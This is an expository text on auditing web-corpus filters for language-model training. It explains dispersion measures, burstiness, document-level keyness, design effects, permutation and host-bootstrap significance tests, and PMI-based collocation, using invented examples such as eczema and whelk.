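Suppose a filter removes 10 million of a billion tokens, including 1,000 of the 10,000 occurrences of each of the words *eczema* and *whelk*. Both words have a G² of about 2,890 and a log ratio of 3.46, and any other measure based on these counts would also be the same for both. But the lost occurrences of *eczema* came from 1,000 different sites, while those of *whelk* all came from one seafood site, which had the word in the menu on each of its 1,000 pages. The loss of *eczema* therefore suggests that the filter tends to remove pages about skin disease, while the loss of *whelk* shows only that it removed one site.

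In linguistics, *dispersion* is how evenly a word's occurrences are spread over a corpus. An auditor can measure the dispersion of a word's removed occurrences to find out whether the loss came from many sources or few.

### Four measures

To measure a word's dispersion, an auditor first divides the corpus into *n* parts, such as pages or sites. Part *i* holds a share *sᵢ* of the corpus's tokens and a share *rᵢ* of the word's occurrences.

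*Range* is the number of parts that contain the word, or that number divided by *n*. If the parts are documents, range is the word's document frequency.

*Juilland's D* (unrelated to the removal rate *D*) dates from a 1964 frequency dictionary of Spanish. It uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the word's relative frequencies in the parts:

Juilland's D = 1 − (σ/μ) / √(*n* − 1)

*Deviation of proportions*, or DP, which Stefan Gries proposed in 2008, compares the word's distribution with the distribution of the text as a whole:

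DP = ½ × Σ |*rᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Gries now prefers the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which makes the same comparison with a formula from information theory. Parts without the word add nothing to the sum:

KL = Σ *rᵢ* log₂(*rᵢ*/*sᵢ*)

For example, suppose a word occurs ten times in a corpus of five equal parts, so each *sᵢ* is 0.2. If all ten occurrences are in one part, that part has a gap of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the other four have gaps of 0.2 each. The gaps add up to 1.6, and DP is half of that, 0.8. If each part has two occurrences, every gap is zero and so is DP.

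| Occurrences in the five parts | Range | Juilland's D | DP | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.32 |

Range stays at 5 even when one part has six of the ten occurrences. DP cannot reach 1 here, because its maximum is 1 minus the share of the smallest part. Some researchers divide DP by that maximum, which makes almost no difference in a corpus with thousands of parts.

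High values mean an even spread for Juilland's D but an uneven one for DP and KL. The R package tlda reverses DP and KL by default so that high values always mean an even spread, according to its guide, *Dispersion analysis*. The package also offers three formulas for DP and several ways of rescaling KL. An audit should state which version of a measure it used and whether high values mean an even or uneven spread.

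### Juilland's D in large corpora

Biber, Reppen and colleagues (2016), in *On the (non)utility of Juilland's D to measure lexical dispersion*, tested D on the British National Corpus. When they divided the corpus into many parts, D values indicated a fairly uniform spread even for words with highly skewed distributions. They found DP more reliable.

The divisor √(*n* − 1) causes the problem. Suppose a word is equally frequent in *k* of *n* equal parts and absent from the rest. Then σ/μ is √(*n*/*k* − 1), and if *n* is much larger than *k*, Juilland's D is about 1 − 1/√*k*, however large the corpus is. A word found on 100 pages out of a million would have a D of 0.90, which looks nearly even, but a DP of 0.9999. If the word occurs in a tenth of the parts, its DP is always 0.9, but its D rises from 0 with 10 parts to 0.70 with 100, 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.97 with 10,000.

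The tlda guide shows the same effect in real data. Most of the 150 words it examines have a Juilland's D close to 1 across the 500 text files of a corpus of British English. Sönning and Egbert (2026), in *Sensitivity of dispersion measures to distributional patterns and corpus design*, found that Carroll's D₂, an older measure based on entropy, also varies with the number of parts. Neither measure suits a web corpus with millions of pages.

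### Pages, hosts and crawls

Linguists typically measure dispersion across the text files in a corpus, according to Sönning's survey in *Advancing our understanding of dispersion measures in corpus research*. In *Lexical dispersion and corpus design*, Egbert, Burch and Biber found that the choice of how to divide the British National Corpus into parts strongly influenced the dispersion of its words. They recommend parts that are linguistically meaningful for the research question. In a web corpus, the parts could be pages, hosts (sites such as en.wikipedia.org) or crawls (snapshots of the web that an archive takes at intervals).

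Suppose the removed set in the opening example has 20,000 pages of 500 words each. The seafood site contributed 1,000 of these pages, and the rest came from 4,750 other hosts with four pages each. Ten crawls contributed equally to the removed text and to each word's losses.

| Parts | Range of *eczema* | Range of *whelk* | DP of *eczema* | DP of *whelk* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
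| Hosts | 1,000 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Crawls | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who measured dispersion by page would find no difference between the words, since both occur once on each of 1,000 pages. Measuring by crawl would make both look perfectly even. The difference appears only when the auditor measures by host, and range shows it much more clearly than DP does.

Hosts are imperfect units too. A single blogging platform may host thousands of unrelated writers, and a spam network may use the same template across thousands of hosts. Copied pages can also make a single text look like many independent losses.

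Dispersion is also harder to interpret in a web corpus because the corpus mixes news, forums, shops and other kinds of text. *Dispersion* (2025), a post about levels of analysis, explains that a score calculated across files of different types combines how widely a word occurs within each type with how much its rate varies between types. If *defendant* is unevenly spread over the removed pages, the reason may just be that the filter removed both court reports and recipes. An auditor who has labels for text types can check this by measuring dispersion within each type.

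### The influence of frequency

A rare word cannot occur in many parts, so dispersion scores partly reflect frequency. Gries (2022), in *What do (most of) our dispersion measures measure (most)?*, gives an example from the Brown corpus, which has 500 parts. *Enormous* and *staining* both occur 37 times, *enormous* in 36 parts and *staining* in one. Their DP values are 0.928 and 0.998, so both look extremely uneven. Yet *enormous* is spread almost as widely as its frequency allows, since 37 occurrences in 37 different parts would still give a DP of about 0.926.

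Over the whole vocabulary of the Brown corpus, the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 96% of the variation in range and in DP, 87% in KL and 81% in Juilland's D. In Sönning and Egbert's simulations, frequency and evenness had roughly the same effect on the scores.

Gries proposes an adjustment that places each word's DP between the lowest and highest values possible for a word of that frequency:

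adjusted DP = (observed − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The value is lowest when the occurrences are spread as evenly as possible and highest when they are all in the smallest part. *Enormous* then scores 0.04 and *staining* 0.999. In the spoken part of the British National Corpus, frequency accounted for 96% of the variation in range but only 31% of the variation in adjusted DP. Gries attributes the remaining correlation to language itself, since frequent words tend to be more evenly spread.

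An auditor can avoid much of the problem by comparing words of similar frequency. Among words that occurred between 2,036 and 5,838 times in the same spoken corpus, Gries found that frequency accounted for only 9% of the variation in dispersion.

Chance also affects these scores. The linguist R. N. Nelson objects that measures such as DP use a perfectly even spread as their benchmark. A word's counts vary from part to part even if its underlying rate is the same everywhere, as *Nelson's (2025) Poisson-based dispersion measure* (2025) explains. Nelson had earlier illustrated the point with a million digits of pi divided into 1,000 bins. Gries defended DP and KL in a reply, *Corrections to Nelson (2023)*.

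The strength of the objection depends on how common the word is. If digits occur at random, each should appear about 100 times per bin and have a DP of about 0.04, which is close to even and supports Gries. But a word that occurs once per part on average would have a DP of about 0.37 by chance. *Eczema* and *whelk* average 0.05 occurrences per removed page, and random scatter would give them a DP of 0.95, the value in the table. For words this rare, DP across pages measures little beyond frequency.

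### Bursts in web text

*Burstiness* is the tendency of a word to occur repeatedly in a few documents. Sharoff's study of OpenWebText and two other web corpora cites Kenneth Church's rule of thumb that if a topical word has a probability *p* of occurring in a text once, its probability of occurring there twice is about *p*/2, not *p*². A word that appears in one text in 1,000 would therefore appear twice in about one text in 2,000, not one in a million.

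Sharoff wanted word frequencies that such bursts would not inflate. A word's median frequency across all documents is not useful for this, because only 73 words occur in more than half of the documents in OpenWebText, so the median is zero for almost every word. Sharoff therefore used only the documents that contain a word to estimate its typical rate and spread, with statistics that extreme values barely affect. He then capped the word's count in any document where its rate was more than 2.24 times the spread above the typical rate.

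In ukWac, a crawl of British websites, capping reduced the count of *library* by 26%, from 375,084 to 277,385. Many pages mention libraries, but programming manuals use the word over and over. Reference lists inflated the count of *cancer* by repeating the names of medical journals. *Nigritude* came from a 2004 contest to get a page to the top of Google's results for the nonsense phrase *nigritude ultramarine*. In OpenWebText, a small number of Spanish pages put words such as *la* among the 1,000 most frequent.

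A filter that removed the leftover contest pages would make *nigritude* a strong keyword, and a capped count would show that a few repetitive pages were responsible. But capping can also hide a real loss. If a filter removed the only detailed site about whelks, an auditor would need to see the burst of *whelk* on that site. Reporting capped counts next to the raw counts is safer than replacing the raw counts.

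### Simple and complex measures compared

Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Dispersion Measures as Predictors of Lexical Decision Time*, compared seven dispersion measures in English, Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. They calculated the measures from YouTube subtitles and used them to predict how quickly people recognise a word, how familiar they find it and how difficult they judge it to be, with 11 datasets across these tasks and languages. Dispersion might help with these predictions because it can distinguish words that are equally frequent. In the English subtitles, *very* and *yeah* both occur about 330,000 times, but *very* appears on 35,000 channels and *yeah* on 19,000.

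The logarithm of range was the only measure that consistently predicted the results better than log frequency. It was also the most useful addition to log frequency, ahead of DP, Juilland's D and the other complex measures. This held when the parts were videos or channels, of which there were thousands. When the parts were only 15 broad categories, taking the logarithm made range a worse predictor.

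The result is encouraging for auditors, because range is easy to calculate and explain. But the study tested how well measures predict people's responses to words, not how accurately they identify the sources of a loss. It also left out Gries's adjusted DP. In Gries's test, which predicted how quickly people recognise spoken English words, frequency combined with adjusted DP did best, though by a small margin. Nohejl and Watanabe criticise that test for using the same data for training and evaluation. Gries's paper describes its predictions as already cross-validated, because the method predicts the recognition time for each word using models that were not trained on that word.

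### Keyness based on documents

Keyness can also account for dispersion. Egbert and Biber (2018), in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, argue that standard keyness treats a corpus as a single block of words, so a keyword may be frequent without being typical of the texts. Their *text dispersion keyness* uses the G² formula but replaces token counts with document counts. In an audit, *a* and *b* become the numbers of removed and retained documents that contain the word, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ become the total numbers of documents in each set.

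A word can be a keyword when G² is calculated from tokens but not when it is calculated from documents. In Gries's comparison of academic texts with the rest of the Brown corpus, *staining* was among the top 50 keywords by G², although all 37 occurrences were in one file. Academic texts make up about 16% of the corpus, so *staining* has a G² of about 136 when calculated from tokens but about 3.7 when calculated from documents, well below the usual threshold of 10.83.

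Egbert and Biber compared their method, which uses document counts, with four others on travel blogs and concluded that it produced the best keyword lists. But one of their criteria was whether a keyword applied generally across the texts, which favours a method based on document counts. In Sönning's test on academic verbs, G² calculated from document counts did considerably worse than the difference in the share of documents containing the word.

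The number of documents that contain a word also depends on how long the documents are. Suppose a word occurs once per 10,000 words in both the removed and retained sets, but removed documents average 1,250 words and retained ones 500. If its occurrences were scattered at random, about 11.8% of removed documents and 4.9% of retained ones would contain it. The word would seem 2.4 times as widespread in the removed set even though the filter had not singled it out. Such a gap in length is realistic, since the highly toxic documents in C4 were much longer than average.

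Document counts would not distinguish *eczema* from *whelk* either, because each word disappeared from 1,000 pages. Host counts would distinguish them, but G² is hard to justify for host counts because a host with pages in both sets would be counted twice.

### Separate results for frequency, association and dispersion

Gries argues that keyness has three components and that analysts should measure each of them:

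- **Frequency** is the logarithm of the word's count in the target corpus, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- **Association** is the KL divergence between the word's split across the two corpora and the split of all tokens. It is negative if the word is rarer than expected in the target.
- **Dispersion** is the word's evenness in the target minus its evenness in the reference corpus, both based on KL.

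In the Brown corpus, the words with the highest dispersion scores for academic writing included *results*, *relatively*, *method* and *conditions*, not the rare technical terms that had perfect association scores. Dispersion and association scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23, so each added information the other lacked.

Gries explains in *Tupleization* why the components should be as independent as possible. Stating a person's assets in euros, dollars and pounds gives three numbers but only one piece of information. An audit that reported a word's count, G² and range could have a similar problem, because all three depend heavily on frequency.

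Before using the dispersion component, auditors should change it to report a word's dispersion in the removed set separately. The component is the difference between a word's dispersion in the removed set and in the retained set, so it is about zero for two very different losses, that of a word spread evenly through both sets and that of a word concentrated on a few hosts in each.

William Platt, a linguist at Lancaster University, reviewed Gries's 2024 book on these ideas. Platt accepts that frequency heavily influences the usual measures but disputes parts of the solution. He points out that "dispersion" can mean how much of a corpus a word reaches, as well as how evenly it is spread. A rare word cannot reach much of a corpus, so a measure of reach is meant to correlate with frequency. Platt also finds no clear evidence that KL is better than more common measures, and gives examples in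 which it or the frequency adjustment ranks words in a questionable order. The book also does not discuss how strongly the choice of corpus parts affects the results. Platt notes that no one knows how often the flaws in traditional measures have led to wrong conclusions.

Platt also defends combined scores because they make ranking transparent and less open to personal bias, and suggests keeping the underlying data alongside them. In the 2025 paper on keyness, Gries prefers separate components but also offers several formulas for combining them, including dispersion + association × frequency. The two writers disagree about the correlation with frequency partly because they want to measure different things. An audit needs both reach and evenness, since the number of hosts affected shows how far a loss extends and the largest host's share shows how concentrated it is.

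### What to report for each key word

For each keyword, an auditor should count the removed documents and hosts that contained it and calculate the share of its removed occurrences that came from the largest host. Recalculating the word's removal rate without that host also helps. The table gives these figures for *eczema*, *whelk* and a third invented case, *sourdough*. The largest host for *sourdough* is a recipe site that lost all 600 of its occurrences of the word.

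| | *eczema* | *whelk* | *sourdough* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences removed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Occurrences retained | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Log ratio | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Documents affected | 1,000 | 1,000 | 350 |
| Hosts affected | 1,000 | 1 | 200 |
| Share of loss from the largest host | 0.1% | 100% | 60% |
| Removal rate without that host | 10% | 0% | 4.3% |

When its largest host is excluded, *whelk* has no loss left to explain. *Sourdough* still has a removal rate about four times the general rate of 1%, so the recipe site accounts for much of the loss but not all. Resampling tests can assess whether the remaining difference could be due to chance.

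The auditor can judge whether a host count is low by comparing it with the counts for other words that lost a similar number of occurrences. If most words that lost about 1,000 occurrences lost them from 600 or more hosts, the 200 hosts for *sourdough* indicate a concentrated loss. When one host dominates, the auditor should look at its pages and check whether the filter removed the whole site or only part of it. A site that was removed entirely may have been on a list of blocked addresses, in which case the words on its pages did not affect its removal.

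## Significance tests when words cluster in documents

Even with its largest host excluded, the word *sourdough* in the invented example lost 4.3% of its occurrences to a filter that removed 1% of all tokens. An auditor may want to know whether chance could have produced that gap. Keyword software usually reports a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if removal had nothing to do with the word. The p-values for chi-square and G² are often far too small because document filters violate an assumption behind both tests.

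### The independence assumption

Both tests assume that each token has the same probability of being removed, independent of the tokens around it. If so, a filter that removes 1% of tokens should remove about 10 of a word's 1,000 occurrences, and rarely fewer than 4 or more than 16. But if those occurrences are in 20 documents with 50 in each, a filter that removes whole documents can remove them only in multiples of 50, such as 0, 50 or 100.

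A significance test is valid only if the unit it analyses is also the unit of sampling, as Bestgen (2017) explains in *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests for analysing vocabulary differences*. Corpus builders select texts and filters remove documents, but chi-square and log-likelihood tests treat each word as the unit.

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) uses the name *Matilda* to illustrate the problem. The name occurs 577 times in 409 works of British fiction, and male authors use it nearly three times as often per million words as female authors do. Chi-square and G² both give p-values below 0.0001 for this difference. But only five texts contain the name, and one of them has 408 of the occurrences. A test that resamples whole texts gives a p-value of 0.78.

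Kilgarriff (2005) objects more broadly in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* that people don't choose words at random, so the hypothesis of no relationship is always false, and a large enough corpus will almost always show this. Kilgarriff compares this to supermarket purchases, where a billion shopping trips would probably show a connection even between products as seemingly unrelated as cat food and shoe polish, perhaps because both sell better on certain days.

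*Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* (Koplenig, 2019) argues that a test needs only the selection of the sample to be random, not the words. *How Random is a Corpus?* (Evert, 2006) likewise uses the metaphor of a library to argue that the randomness lies in the choice of corpus. In an audit, the filter selects documents, so the test should treat documents as its units. This solves the clustering problem, although trivial differences will still be statistically significant in a very large corpus.

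### The design effect

The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of a count. Suppose a document contains *m* occurrences of a word, each with variance *v*, and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their total is *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v*. If they were independent it would be *mv*, so the ratio is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In an audit, ρ measures how strongly occurrences in the same document tend to be removed or kept together. For a filter that cuts passages out of documents, it might be 0.4. If a word has 1,000 occurrences in 20 documents, then *m* is 50 and the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.4 = 20.6. The 1,000 occurrences therefore carry as much information as about 49 independent ones (1,000/20.6).

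For a filter that removes whole documents, ρ is 1, because it keeps or removes all occurrences in a document together. The design effect is then 50, so the 1,000 occurrences count as only 20 independent ones. If the filter removes one of the 20 documents containing the word and 1% of all tokens, the word has a removal rate of 5% and a G² of 83, far above the usual threshold of 10.83. Dividing by 50 gives 1.7, well below the threshold. A direct calculation leads to the same conclusion, since removing 1% of documents at random would remove at least one of the 20 about 18% of the time.

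Real words are rarely spread so evenly over the documents that contain them. When ρ is 1, the equivalent number of independent occurrences is the square of the word's total count divided by the sum of its squared counts per document. *Matilda* has counts of 408, 155, 11, 2 and 1, so its 577 occurrences are equivalent to 577²/190,615, or about 1.7, independent occurrences.

A stricter threshold for G² cannot correct this, because the design effect varies from word to word. In the newswire articles cited in *A statistical significance testing approach for measuring term burstiness* (Sarria Hurtado, Mullen and colleagues, 2023), *boycott* and *somewhat* are about equally frequent, but *boycott* is clustered and *somewhat* is widely spread. A threshold high enough for *boycott* would miss real differences in how often *somewhat* occurs.

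### False positives in random splits

Kilgarriff split the British National Corpus into random halves and showed that chi-square exaggerates differences, but Gries objected that a single split might have been unrepresentative. Lijffijt and colleagues repeated the random split 500 times. Each time, they assigned 200 fiction texts to one corpus and 200 to another, using only the first 2,000 words of each text. They then applied six tests to each of 3,302 words that occurred at least 50 times.

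Any difference between such corpora is due to chance, so a sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of splits, below 0.01 in 1%, and so on. The researchers checked whether each word's 500 p-values followed this pattern. With G², 65% of words departed from it, and with chi-square 57.6% did, including some of the most frequent and evenly spread words. With three tests based on frequencies in individual texts (the t-test, the Wilcoxon test and a bootstrap), between 3.6% and 4.8% of words did, all of them infrequent and poorly dispersed. These percentages are shares of words with unreliable p-values, not rates of false positives.

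When the researchers randomly assigned individual words instead of texts, G² no longer did worse than the t-test or the Wilcoxon test, so clustering within texts was the cause. The text-based tests have limits too. The t-test and the Wilcoxon test failed for nearly half of the words that occurred between 20 and 50 times, and the bootstrap did best for these words.

In *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, Bestgen shuffled the texts of five corpora of English from different countries 10,000 times and ran chi-square tests on each shuffle. The threshold was so strict that only about ten shuffles should have produced any significant words, but every shuffle did, with an average of 577 false positives. Excluding poorly dispersed words reduced the average to 170.

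Tests based on texts can miss many real differences, however. In the 2017 study, Bestgen compared a million words of British English with a million of American English, then checked in much larger corpora whether each significant word was more frequent in the same variety. G² gave 805 significant words, of which 81% passed the check. A permutation test gave 104, of which 99% passed. A word with no real difference has about an even chance of passing, so with 151 failures, roughly 300 of the 805 words were probably false positives. That leaves about 500 real differences, most of which the permutation test missed. An auditor who uses such a test with a strict threshold should not treat the words it doesn't flag as unaffected.

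### Shuffling the labels

A *permutation test* turns the random-removal baseline into a p-value. Mildenberger describes a version that works with any measure of keyness. Applied to a filter, it has five steps:

1. For each document in the input set, record its length, its count of each word and its label, "removed" or "retained".
2. Calculate each word's log ratio from the real labels, adding a small constant to the counts to avoid dividing by zero.
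3. Shuffle the labels among the documents, so that the number of removed documents stays the same, and recalculate every log ratio.
4. Repeat the third step many times.
5. For each word, count the shuffles that gave a log ratio at least as high as the real one. Add one to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus one.

The result is a one-sided p-value for unusually heavy loss. Each document keeps all its words, so the shuffles reproduce the clustering without any estimate of ρ.

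Consider a word that occurs 50 times in each of 20 documents of similar length, and a filter that removes 1% of all documents. The p-value is 0.18 if the filter removes one of the 20, 0.017 if it removes two and 0.001 if it removes three. G² would already be far past its significance threshold if the filter removed only one.

Mildenberger tested the method on 1,844 transcripts of debates in the Irish parliament, about half from the 1990s and half from the following decade. By the usual G² test, about 40% of the 193,170 distinct words differed in frequency between the decades at the 5% level. Mildenberger then randomly relabelled the transcripts 100 times, which removed any real difference. In most relabellings, G² still produced many more significant words than it should have, while the permutation test usually did not.

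In *Change-point analysis of textual data*, Milošević and Perovic (2026) looked for changes in word frequencies over time. They simulated documents that differed in their mix of vocabulary, and found that p-values were more reliable when calculated by resampling entire documents than by generating each document's words independently from one shared distribution.

### Resampling hosts

Shuffling page labels does not account for the clustering of *whelk*, which lost 1,000 occurrences on 1,000 pages of one seafood site. If the 9,000 retained occurrences are also on separate pages, the word appears on 10,000 pages, and removing 1% of pages at random would take about 100 of them. A loss of 1,000 therefore looks overwhelmingly significant. But the pages of a site tend to be kept or removed together, as the occurrences on a page are. Shuffling labels among hosts instead is rarely possible, because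 most filters remove some of a host's pages and keep others.

A *bootstrap* avoids this difficulty. The auditor draws hosts at random from the input set, with replacement, until the sample has as many hosts as the set. Each host brings all its pages with their real labels, and a host drawn twice counts twice. The auditor then calculates the word's removal rate in the sample, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of these rates gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

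Any given host is missing from about 37% of the draws, so a word whose loss depends on one host has a very wide interval. If the retained occurrences are spread thinly over many hosts, the three example words have roughly these intervals:

| | Removal rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *eczema* | 10% | 9.4% to 10.6% |
| *sourdough* | 10% | 4% to 20% |
| *whelk* | 10% | 0% to 25% |

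The interval for *whelk* includes the general rate of 1%, so its loss could easily be due to chance in which sites were in the crawl. The interval for *sourdough* excludes 1%, although its removal rate is very uncertain.

The bootstrap test used by Lijffijt and colleagues resamples each corpus separately, drawing the same number of texts from both, and counts how often the difference between them changes direction. Bestgen (2017) criticises this procedure because it does not simulate the case where the corpora do not differ, and because it reduces the larger corpus to the size of the smaller one. For a filter that removes 1% of documents, this reduction would discard most of the information about the retained set.

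### Shuffling within length, site or topic

The simple permutation test assumes that the removed and retained documents are comparable in length and type, but few filters satisfy this assumption. Drawing random documents of the same lengths as the removed ones corrects for differences in length, but not in type.

A more general solution is to shuffle labels only within groups of similar documents, or *strata*. Mildenberger suggests this for corpora that mix tweets and newspaper articles, where each kind of text would keep its original number of labels.

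For example, suppose a crawl contains 100,000 forum pages and 900,000 news pages. A filter removes 20% of the forum pages and 1% of the news pages, or 2.9% of the total. The word *thanks* appears on 30,000 of the forum pages and 9,000 of the news pages. If the filter removes pages with and without the word at the same rate within each type, it removes 6,000 + 90 = 6,090 pages containing *thanks*, or 15.6% of them, more than five times the overall rate. Shuffling across the whole crawl would remove only about 1,131 such pages on average, so the loss would appear highly significant. Shuffling within forums and within news would remove about 6,090 on average, which matches the actual loss.

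Both results are useful. The corpus did lose *thanks* at a high rate, and a model trained on it will see the word less often. The stratified test shows that this happened because the filter removed forum pages. If the filter had instead removed 9,000 of the 30,000 forum pages containing the word, the stratified test would also have given a very small p-value. Even then, the filter might have removed those pages because of something else on them, such as an email address next to the word.

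The choice of strata determines what the test can detect. Length bands are a sensible minimum for any filter with length rules. Shuffling within sites removes the influence of site-wide decisions, but a site that lost all or none of its pages contributes nothing, because its pages all have the same label. *Whelk* would therefore get a p-value of 1. Topic strata are risky when the auditor wants to investigate the topic itself. If a filter is meant to remove medical text, shuffling separately within medical and non-medical pages would hide most of its effect on the word *diagnosis*.

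### Testing many thousands of words

As with the conservative log ratio, the auditor has to correct for the number of words tested. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 500,000 words, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0000001, which limits the chance of any false positives to 5%.

Permutation tests need a very large number of shuffles to reach such thresholds, because the smallest p-value they can give is 1/(number of shuffles + 1). Ten million shuffles would barely be enough here, and the threshold in Bestgen's study of five corpora required 509,920,000. *Bootstrap Test*, the web page for the bootstrap code, suggests 9,999 resamples, which cannot give a p-value below 0.0001. Mildenberger recommends millions of shuffles and regards 10,000 as too few for real applications.

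Each shuffle requires adding up the counts of every word in every document. For a million pages with 200 different words each, that is 200 million additions. At a billion additions per second, one processor core would need about 23 days for ten million shuffles. Mildenberger reduces the computation by running a few thousand shuffles for all words and continuing only for words with small p-values. The work is also easy to divide among machines, and Mildenberger's R package, *Keyword Analysis Using Permutation Tests* (2023), includes a function that combines the results.

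A less demanding correction controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the words declared significant. Lijffijt and colleagues used it with a limit of 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. That word and every word before it are declared significant. If 5,000 of 500,000 words qualify, the threshold is 0.0005, and tens of thousands of shuffles can estimate p-values of that size well. When people will read and check the resulting list, a small share of false positives is usually acceptable.

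Some words cannot reach significance even if the filter removes every document that contains them. If the filter removes half of all documents, a word that appears in 20 documents would lose all 20 by chance with a probability of about 0.000001, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000001. An auditor can exclude such words before testing to reduce the number of tests, but should report that they were too rare to assess.

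Neither correction fixes a test that assumes independent words, since Bestgen's 577 false positives per shuffle remained after a Bonferroni correction. Bestgen also tried raising the chi-square threshold until only 10 of the 10,000 shuffles produced a significant word. This reduced the significant words in the real comparison from over a thousand to 31 and excluded *color* and *center*, two obvious markers of American English. The single threshold had to be high enough for the most clustered words, which made it too high for others. A permutation test avoids this problem by comparing each word with its own shuffled results.

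### When every removed document has been counted

A developer who has kept the removed set can count every word in it. If a filter removed 10% of a word's occurrences and 1% of all tokens, those percentages have no sampling error. Koplenig notes that significance tests are superfluous when researchers have surveyed a whole population. A model trained on the retained set would be missing those occurrences even if a test gave a large p-value.

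Sampling error matters again when the auditor has only a sample. An outside researcher who receives 100,000 randomly chosen documents from each set can use the tests above to draw conclusions about the full sets. Koplenig, who opposes most significance testing in corpus linguistics, accepts this use because the population exists and the sample is random.

Predictions about future crawls are harder to justify. Mildenberger defends treating a corpus as a sample from an abstract population, much as medical researchers treat the patients in a study as representative of people who will fall ill later. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, point out that a test based on resampling documents requires this assumption. Koplenig argues that researchers who make this assumption must show that their data resemble a random sample from that population,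 which they can seldom do, and recommends repeating the study on new data instead.

Filter developers can follow that advice more easily than most linguists, because they can run the same filter on the next crawl and see whether the same words lose the most. But successive crawls revisit many of the same sites, so the filter would probably remove the seafood site again, and *whelk* with it. Comparing only hosts that were not in the first crawl would show whether the filter removes other pages about whelks.

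Resampling is still useful when the counts are complete and no one wants to generalise. A permutation p-value then shows how often randomly removing the same number of documents would produce as large a loss. A bootstrap over hosts shows how much a result depends on a few sites, and Vallebueno and colleagues recommend the same check for documents. An audit that reports either figure for a fully counted corpus should say what it measures and avoid the word "significant", which readers would take as a claim about text beyond the corpus.

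## Collocation and the changed surroundings of a word

Suppose a filter removes 10% of all tokens and 10% of the occurrences of *transgender*. The word's log ratio is zero, so it would not appear on any keyword list. But the filter might have removed most pages about medical care and discrimination law while keeping pages about films and celebrities. A model trained on the retained set would then be trained on text that uses the word as often as before, but in a narrower range of contexts.

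Linguists study a word's contexts through *collocation*, the tendency of two words to occur near each other more often than their frequencies predict. They often measure it with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often two events occur together and how often they would if they were independent. Auditors have also used PMI to measure the association between a word and removal. This shows how heavily a filter removes the word, but not whether the word's surroundings have changed.

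### PMI between a word and removal

If an auditor picks a token at random from the input set, the probability that it is a given word is *F*/*N*, and the probability that the filter removed it is *D*. The probability of both is *dF*/*N*. PMI compares this with the product of the two separate probabilities:

PMI(word, removal) = log₂[(*dF*/*N*) / (*D* × *F*/*N*)] = log₂(*d*/*D*)

This is the log ratio a word would have with the input set as the reference, so it has the same ceiling, log₂(1/*D*), which is lower for stricter filters:

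| Share of all tokens removed (*D*) | PMI if *d* = 10% | PMI if *d* = 50% | PMI if *d* = 100% (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.32 | 5.64 | 6.64 |
| 10% | 0 | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| 50% | −2.32 | 0 | 1 |

PMI scores from filters of different strictness are not comparable, because a word that loses a tenth of its occurrences to the lightest filter gets the same score, 3.32, as a word that the middle filter removes entirely.

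*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used PMI to rank 22 identity terms by their association with removal by C4's blocklist. This works well within a single filter, because *D* is constant and PMI puts the terms in the same order as their removal rates. The highest possible PMI still depends on whether the auditor counts documents or tokens. The blocklist cut C4 from 395 to 365 million documents, a loss of 7.6%, but from 198 to 156 billion tokens, a loss of 21%. A term that disappeared completely would therefore score 3.7 by documents and 2.2 by tokens.

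The log ratio between the removed and retained sets has no upper limit. It equals a word's PMI with removal minus its PMI with retention, or log₂(*d*/*D*) − log₂[(1 − *d*)/(1 − *D*)]. An auditor who publishes PMI scores should also give *d* and *D* so readers can calculate either measure.

### Measures of association between words

Before counting a word's neighbours, an auditor has to decide how near a neighbour must be. *Analyzing Co-occurrence Data* (Gries and Durrant, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of co-occurrence: words within a fixed distance of each other, often four or five words, words in the same sentence or paragraph, and words in a grammatical relation. The fixed distance is called a *window*. Small windows pick up set phrases such as *bread and butter*, and larger ones pick up topics. The examples below use four words on either side, so each occurrence has eight neighbouring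 positions.

Let *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) be the frequencies of two words in a set of *N* tokens, and let *f*(*x*,*y*) be the number of times *y* occurs in a window around *x*. Four common measures are:

- **PMI** = log₂[*f*(*x*,*y*) × *N* / (*f*(*x*) × *f*(*y*))].
- **Normalised PMI** = PMI / −log₂[*f*(*x*,*y*)/*N*]. It is 1 if the words occur only together, and approaches −1 as their co-occurrence becomes vanishingly rare.
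- **logDice** = 14 + log₂[2*f*(*x*,*y*) / (*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*))].
- **G²** uses the keyness formula, with the text inside the windows as the target corpus and the rest of the set as the reference.

*Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) proposed PMI for word pairs. It notes that the formula ignores the number of positions in the window. A window of eight positions adds log₂8 = 3 to every score, so a pair that co-occurs only by chance scores about 3 instead of 0. The constant cancels when an auditor compares sets using the same window.

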